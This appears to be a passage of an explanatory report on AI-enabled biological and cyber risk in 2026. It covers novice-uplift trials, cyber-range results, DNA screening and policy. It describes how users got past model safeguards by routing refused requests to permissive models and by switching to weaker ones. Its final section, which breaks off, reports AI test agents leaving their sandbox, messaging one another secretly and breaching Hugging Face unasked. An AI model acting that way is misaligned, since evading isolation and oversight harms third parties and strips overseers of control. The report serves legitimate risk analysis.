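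The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had asked for several pieces, including the correct ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people in the AI group whose final attempt used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, which is a respectable rate for beginners.

This fits the original results. Assembling DNA was the only one of the five tasks at which the AI group did worse than the internet group, and Hong and colleagues had noticed that models often produced incorrect sequences for it. If all 60 people had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those 29 may have been more capable to begin with. A better result on this task also would not have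 made it any easier to produce the virus afterwards.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models and found that those from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also answer badly written questions much better, which matters because beginners often don't know what to ask. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but no one knows how much more, because good answers to old questions don't show what a novice would do with them in the laboratory.

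### Tests on a computer

The benefit of AI to novices is much clearer on tasks they can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

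A critique titled *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices with AI still answered most questions wrong. Those percentages imply a ratio nearer 3.4, so 4.16 is presumably an adjusted estimate. The comparison with experts also needs some care, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had much longer. The study was small, with 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written problems.

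The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which may be the study's most useful finding. A person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can make a strong model's work worse. Some of that lost performance will probably come back as people learn to use AI or as agents take over more of the work. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards, though these were models from 2025.

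The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published safety assessment of one of its 2026 models, describes a trial of biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in biological weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8, and even the best protocol had two critical failures. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 on its own, slightly better than the biologists who used it.

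In another of Anthropic's trials, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The model tended to elaborate on bad ideas instead of pointing out their flaws. Specialists who tested it separately found that it could condense weeks of reading into one session. But they also found that it tended to suggest complicated schemes over simple ones and presented guesses as confidently as facts.

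These are small trials that a company ran on its own product, and writing a protocol falls far short of carrying it out. Still, the trials suggest that in early 2026 AI was useful to trained people but a poor substitute for expert judgment.

### Whether hands-on skill is a real barrier

People who think AI can't turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker usually point to what biologists call "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people learn by practice rather than from books. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty.

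| Skill | Time to acquire it, as Jia and colleagues estimate |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a serious obstacle to novices, but they argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in a competition to engineer living systems.

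The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half the internet group grew human cells without a teacher, though this was supposed to depend on tacit skills that people learn from a mentor. Five beginners completed the core workflow without AI. In the DNA task, much of the failure came from wrong choices made on a computer, which is the sort of barrier that better models remove.

But about 94% of participants did not finish, even though someone else had built and stocked their laboratory. Anthropic says that even a perfect protocol for the virus in its trial would leave a significant gap, because the work is hard for experts too. More dangerous projects would probably also run into more problems that no manual covers, although no ethical trial can test this directly. A lack of hands-on skill probably stops many people today, but this barrier is weaker than it seemed a few years ago,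 and no government maintains it or can strengthen it.

### Novices or trained people

Specialists disagree about whether novices or trained people are the greater worry. The argument for worrying more about novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose that one American in a million, or roughly 300 people, would kill on a huge scale if they could. With perhaps 200,000 biology PhDs in the country, there's a good chance that none of the 300 has one. On these invented figures, a trained person would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose an equal danger.

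A factor of 1,500 is easier to believe if a novice's chance is close to zero. Two past cases also give some reason to worry about trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees. The FBI concluded that an American biodefense researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Trained people can probably also benefit from AI sooner than novices, because they know what to ask and can spot many of the wrong answers. If so, trials with novices give a late warning. By the time a beginner can complete the whole workflow with AI, people with some training may have been using it to fill their own gaps for a year or two. In its account, METR calls for trials with expert teams but warns that they will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is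 difficult to measure, and the work is more sensitive.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as AI making it easier for less skilled people and states to develop one.

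The greatest danger may come from people between novice and expert, who have a biology degree, some laboratory experience and one or two gaps that AI could fill. Several of Anthropic's testers independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least, although one cautioned that users are also least likely to notice its mistakes there. The large laboratory trial did not include people with this background, so there is less evidence about them than about other groups.

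### The five cases that Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the first detailed account by an AI company of possible biological misuse on its own platform. It describes five cases. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and most had links to state institutions or state-funded research.

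The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to do gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists disguised access to American models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

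In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher used weaker models. Anthropic judges that these gave mostly clerical help.

The safeguards made much less difference in other cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application, in about an hour, on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two more cases involved venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from obtaining known mass-casualty weapons, but these users were experts working on new molecules, so their work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned their accounts.

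Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who saw the findings in advance, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. The published details don't establish that. The same kind of research can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists may have been secretive more to get around regional blocks than to hide the purpose of their work.

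People can also work on a weapons program without knowing its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet program that employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A filter that checks one request at a time has little chance of detecting a purpose that is hidden even from some of a program's own staff.

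### How much depends on model safeguards

By mid-2026 Anthropic no longer said that its best models were too weak to be dangerous. It judged that Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if run without safeguards. It still thought the model fell short of the level needed for new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5, a model on general release, could also significantly help a malicious user.

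The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a risky request, a less capable model answers instead. An update in August cut these switches by about 85%, mostly by letting through ordinary questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still no use for professional biology or drug development.

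SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how easily one of these protections can weaken from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, before its release in November. The model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. Experts averaged about 22% on the same test.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to monitor conversations. SecureBio switched off the classifiers and asked for help in getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. With the classifiers on, every version refused every request.

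Customers were therefore never exposed to the flaw, and the outside testing worked as it should. But for a time nearly all the protection came from a single layer, a classifier, which an attacker may find a way around. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, and it scored about 70% on the same screening-evasion test, so the model still had the dangerous ability and only the safeguards kept users from reaching it.

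That makes the risk hard to contain for long. Somebody who steals a model can run it without its maker's classifiers. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. The platform in Anthropic's first case could send the request to another company instead of breaking a safeguard.

None of this requires superintelligence, and of the three proposed bans, only the Sanders–Casar bill directly targets help with biological weapons. Anthropic's own assessment of Fable 5 could be used against the company in a case under that bill, whatever filters Anthropic had added, because the bill would make it illegal merely to possess such a system.

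Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus, and that developers often release new biological models without basic safety checks. A model limited to genetics could not be a superintelligence under any of the definitions.

Some laws place general duties on developers, but the companies' biological safeguards are otherwise voluntary. Gounder's main complaint about the five cases, in *Anthropic report* (2026), is that no law required the company to act as it did. METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good classifiers take months to develop. That seems right, especially for open-weight models, whose makers can't add a filter later.

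### DNA synthesis screening

An attacker who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from companies. These suppliers can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening is an attractive safeguard because it doesn't depend on any AI company and works the same way whether the customer got help from AI, a textbook or a colleague.

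In the United States, screening was voluntary until recently. On November 5, 2026, the government published a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from officially approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, the rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so they should be fully in force by about October 2027.

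Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes it but thinks some key wording is too vague. The biggest gap is that the policy covers only researchers with federal money, which an independent attacker is unlikely to have. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simplest to screen all their customers, which is plausible, but the policy doesn't require it. Endy adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to make the system work, has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money.

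Congress could extend the screening duty to everyone. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the necessary legislative text already exists. The main candidate is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the think tank AEI, it would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and mock attacks to test whether the screening works. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

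Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) covers a June appeal for it backed by the heads of the major AI companies and some of their critics. California has considered its own screening bill, but an opinion article in The Scientist warns that buyers could easily evade rules that differ from state to state.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. That might work well for suppliers that export, but it would not affect those that sell only in their own countries.

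Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet these targets, up to a fifth of them might not be screening properly. They also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers those are.

AI is also making screening harder, since a model may be able to redesign a sequence so that the software doesn't recognize it but it still does harm. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could design DNA that evaded screening or DNA that would assemble properly, but it couldn't reliably design DNA that did both. SecureBio's later result with GPT-6.2 Astra came from a different test, so the two results don't show a trend. Still, they mean that screening software will need regular updates, with AI companies' refusals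 as a second barrier in the meantime, since neither would be enough by itself.

### Laboratory oversight and pandemic defenses

Screening would have done little to hinder the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, because they had institutional support and at least one group probably already had physical samples. The relevant controls for such scientists are laboratory rules on who approves an experiment, who inspects the building, and who may handle dangerous organisms. Bettelheim and Owens describe American oversight of high-risk research as a patchwork of laws and agencies, and Gounder finds gaps in the federal rules on gain-of-function work. Closing those gaps would help in the United States, but American rules don't apply to a foreign military institute.

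The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran its Biopreparat weapons program while a party to it. A ban on superintelligence would not fix that. Against a state program, the more realistic aims are probably to make the strongest models harder to access and to get early warning. Anthropic's disclosure is a modest example of early warning, since the company saw work that outsiders might never have known about.

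Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures against future pandemics. These measures work even if nobody identifies the attacker, the AI model or the DNA supplier. They also help against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack ever comes. But they mostly limit the damage after an outbreak has started, and a fast-spreading pathogen could kill a great many people before a new vaccine was ready.

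AI could shorten that delay. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in defense deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. But a model safeguard that blocks virology also blocks people who are trying to make vaccines, as Fable 5's restrictions do. Anthropic has started to verify life scientists so that it can loosen the restrictions for them. It will have to tell them apart from customers like those in its five cases, who also had real institutional affiliations and respectable research plans.

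## Cyberattack tests of 2026 and the risk to essential systems

An AI agent can carry out every step of most cyberattacks through a computer, so these attacks don't require the hands-on laboratory work that stopped most beginners in the biology trials. Researchers can also test the whole task safely on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs such tests on networks it calls cyber ranges.

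### Three simulated networks

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

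Success on long chains like this can come suddenly, because a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole chain. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all 32 about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete them about 72% of the time.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site, where computers control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial ones. A month later a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

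AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had none because AISI wanted to know whether models could find their own way through a well-designed network.

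| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
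| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the $168 median, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts.

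AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had underestimated the pace before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task AI could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

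### The gap between Zero Energy and a real network

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes the same point about public use.

The network's machines also had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice the intrusion and shut it down. This is probably the most important omission, because a median run of more than 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of time. The models were also not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas an attacker who sets one off on a real network may lose access within minutes.

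A setup error gave the models a further advantage. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could have completed the whole attack from outside. Real attackers can sometimes buy or steal their first access, though, so the later stages are still a concern.

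Some of the other differences make Zero Energy harder than a real target. It had no careless employees or forgotten old servers, and most large organizations have many of both. It was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual now, and it's hard to know whether that made the test easier or harder. AISI thinks that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so it has no figures comparable to those for uplift in biology.

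The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any in the harder "elite" category.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI assigns its cyber ratings under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Before Astra, its strongest models had reached only "High". A model is rated "Critical" if, without human help, it can find "zero-days" (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a complete, new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

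OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could no longer rule out the rating for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. By then the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI rated its own product, but AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support the rating for both Astra models.

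A "Critical" rating describes what a model can do and doesn't prevent its release. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its safeguards made severe harm sufficiently unlikely. Those safeguards have to guard against both criminals using the model and the model itself attacking something nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate monitoring systems, but a persistent attacker can try many times.

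Astra isn't superintelligent, so most of the skills for a serious intrusion don't require superintelligence. Developers would also struggle to build human-level general AI without those skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A ban on superintelligence alone would let that progress continue, and the hacking ability would come with it. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem by making hacking ability itself a forbidden trait, but it would also ban many of the models defenders use.

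### What attackers have done so far

For most of 2026, real attacks fell well short of what the tests showed was possible. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but attacks did not rise comparably, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Even then, experts had not seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the number being fixed, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

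Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Investigators often need weeks to work out what happened in a breach, so a low count for a recent month is weak evidence that few attacks occurred. The attackers used software designed for authorized practice attacks, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But the NCSC stressed that they exploited only familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave the typical attacker no new ability, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). So far AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, but it hasn't produced a new kind of disaster.

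States are using AI for cyberattacks too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a large espionage campaign in 2025 that AI conducted almost entirely. It also mentions reported attacks by suspected Chinese state actors on several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it has some commercial interest in raising alarm. Spies also usually want the victim's computers to keep working, so espionage is a poor guide to how often anyone will try to destroy systems.

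The October emergency over PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, came closer to a large-scale disaster. On October 21, PHP's maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*. News of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could update, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December retrospective, *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

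By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The NCSC's late-November account of familiar weaknesses doesn't suggest that a wave of PHP attacks followed. This was an encouraging result for defenders, since AI had found the flaws. It depended on the right people finding them first and on large organizations being willing to inconvenience their users temporarily.

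In mid-November a run of outages looked to many people like the feared attack. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures within a week, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies had found no evidence that an attack caused the outages or that they were connected. The outages do show that a rich country can absorb this much disruption without a catastrophe.

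### When a cyberattack becomes a catastrophe

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is a useful benchmark because it was about as destructive as any cyberattack so far. Russian military hackers released a program in Ukraine that spread by itself and destroyed data, and it reached companies around the world within hours. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, published in Wired in 2018, reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. In Ukraine the program hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies and two airports. The shipping company Maersk spent about ten days rebuilding almost its whole computer network.

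OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, NotPetya did about a twentieth of the economic damage required, and it caused no known mass loss of life. An attack could do ten times as much financial damage as NotPetya and still fall short of the economic threshold.

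Deaths from a cyberattack are likely to come from the loss of services that people can't do without for long. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes water, power and emergency care as functions that can be down for only hours before people get hurt. Most of them have some backup. A hospital sends ambulances elsewhere, a town brings in bottled water, and engineers from one power company help another. But these backups depend on neighboring services still working. If an attack disabled every hospital in a region, ambulances would have nowhere to go, and if it disabled hundreds of water systems at once, there would be too few trucks to deliver bottled water.

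Recovery time matters just as much. A company can reinstall its software from backups in days, but replacing damaged machinery may take far longer. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article Siemens Energy contributed to the trade publication POWER Magazine, contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a flaw with the months a utility needs to recover. Siemens Energy serves these utilities, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Still, a power cut of several weeks would eventually stop water pumps, refrigeration and hospital generators, and the death toll could be very large.

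A catastrophic attack would therefore probably have to hit many essential services at once and keep them down. Human hackers find this hard partly because industrial sites differ. A method that works on one water plant may be useless at the next, so attackers must study each one separately. Only a few governments have enough skilled people to do this at scale. Copies of a capable AI agent could do much of that work in parallel. This seems to be the most important way human-level AI could change the risk, and it requires no superhuman ability.

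However, no test comes close to demonstrating the full attack. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower involved one simulated site. Nobody has publicly tested whether agents could disable hundreds of different plants before operators disconnected them or switched them to manual control. Motive also limits the danger, because criminals generally want a ransom and governments that could cause a long blackout have to fear retaliation. Neither consideration would restrain a small group that wanted mass death, but in the past such a group would have lacked the staff to carry out such an attack.

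There is thus strong evidence that AI below superintelligence can break into computer systems, but only suggestive evidence that it could cause mass death this way. The NCSC warns in *Cyber chief* that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Defenders' head start

One response is to let defenders use a dangerous model first. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and then planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. In November it added a specialized model for finding flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model as better at staying within the limits researchers set. Companies make most of these decisions themselves, although in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

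The head start helps only if defenders use it. A large software company can run a new model over its code and send a fix to millions of customers, but a rural water company may have nobody who could apply for access, let alone act on the results. Ellis calls such operators "cyber-poor", a term from the security specialist Josh Corman. Safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and to interrupt some legitimate security work.

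Open-weight models limit how long this arrangement can last. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. If that lag holds, an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would appear around March or April 2027. This date is a rough guess, since the lag could lengthen if developers find Astra's skills hard to reproduce, or shorten if someone steals a model. By the same estimate, open models should have matched Mythos Preview's April abilities by about October or November, which roughly fits the NCSC's remark about cheap, capable open models.

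Refusals and restricted access therefore only delay misuse, and their value depends on how many weaknesses people fix during those six or seven months. A ban in one country wouldn't extend that delay much if developers elsewhere kept publishing models. Booz Allen found meaningful offensive ability in both American and Chinese models.

### Faster patching and its costs

After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* urged every organization to reconsider its risks. It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both recommendations are old and also work against human attackers. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a fix for one of the flaws the attack used. Many victims hadn't installed it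 on all their machines, and a single machine without the fix could endanger the updated ones around it.

Patching quickly has its own dangers. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage in November to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported. In a power station or an intensive care ward, a bad update may do more harm than leaving the flaw unpatched for another week. Operators therefore test updates carefully and wait for a planned shutdown to install them, and they still have good reason to do so when told to patch within hours.

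These operators may be better off limiting the physical harm a successful intrusion can do. Ellis argues that most of the fixes for cyber threats come from engineering. A mechanical valve can prevent dangerous pressure regardless of the commands the pump receives, and staff who have practiced running a plant by hand can keep water flowing after its network goes down. These measures work even when operators don't know which model an attacker used or which flaw it found.

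### Security duties for essential services

Voluntary advice tends to reach organizations that were already paying attention. The 100-day program Ellis describes, which ends on December 10, is meant for neglected organizations, but only about 100 people joined its opening call. Booz Allen wants the United States to set a binding deadline for critical infrastructure to be ready for AI attacks.

The European Union's NIS2 directive already requires operators in energy, water, health and transport to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, or face large fines. American rules are patchier. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. The associations' objection about cost was reasonable, because a small utility that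 can't afford to meet a requirement will mostly produce paperwork. A government that imposes one should probably pay for much of the work.

Reserving strict checks for the riskiest equipment would also help. Executive Order 14421 aims to secure the American power grid's equipment while the country wants to expand the grid quickly. In *Securing the Bulk-Power System While Advancing Speed and Affordability*, Krejsa and Benich recommend that officials concentrate on the parts that could do the most harm if an adversary controlled them. That would mean closely scrutinizing control software but not cable that can't receive instructions.

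Security duties seem the best available instrument against catastrophic cyber risk. They protect against attacks by closed models, open models and people, and they keep working after the six-month head start runs out. But they take effect slowly, because even if a government passed a good law tomorrow, every water company would need years to replace its old equipment.

### Whether AI favors attack or defense

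Optimists about the long run point out that defenders own the code. They can search it before release, with full access and as much computing power as they can afford, and a single fix can protect every user. A program has a limited number of serious flaws, so if AI can find nearly all of them cheaply, attackers who later use the same model will find few. Horne said the Linux project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The PHP audits found two critical flaws before any known attacker did. AI can also rewrite old software in languages that prevent whole classes of error.

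Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI favors attackers for now. He starts from the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defense a political one. An attacker can let an AI agent act freely and doesn't much care if it breaks something. A defender who does the same may shut down the company, and so needs permission, testing and a budget. Better models solve technical problems directly, but they help much less with getting a finance director to approve replacing a working server.

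The supply of flaws may not run out either, and an attacker needs only one to get in. Companies now use AI to write new code very quickly, and each new program has its own mistakes. Attackers can also study each published fix to learn where to look on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

The two arguments mostly concern different defenders. The optimists' argument is convincing for a browser or a phone, whose maker has excellent engineers and can update nearly every copy overnight. Chismon's argument fits a hospital with 15-year-old scanners much better, and essential services have a lot of equipment like that. AI may well make the best software safer than it has ever been while leaving services that rely on old equipment more exposed for years.

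A fall in the number of serious flaws that strong models find in mature, well-audited software would be one sign that defenders were winning. In the autumn of 2026, the number of fixes was still rising. This could mean that a successful cleanup was in its early stages, or that there were far more flaws than anyone had thought.

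## The Hugging Face breach and the risk from misaligned agents

In most of the attacks described so far, a person chose the target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The breach is the best-documented case of misalignment causing damage outside the company that built the system.

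The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test found one another and traded messages on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

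Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and read more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could redact their findings, though they say any important redaction is noted in the text. They mostly studied the week of July 7 to 13, so most of what is known about the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI.

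### The damage

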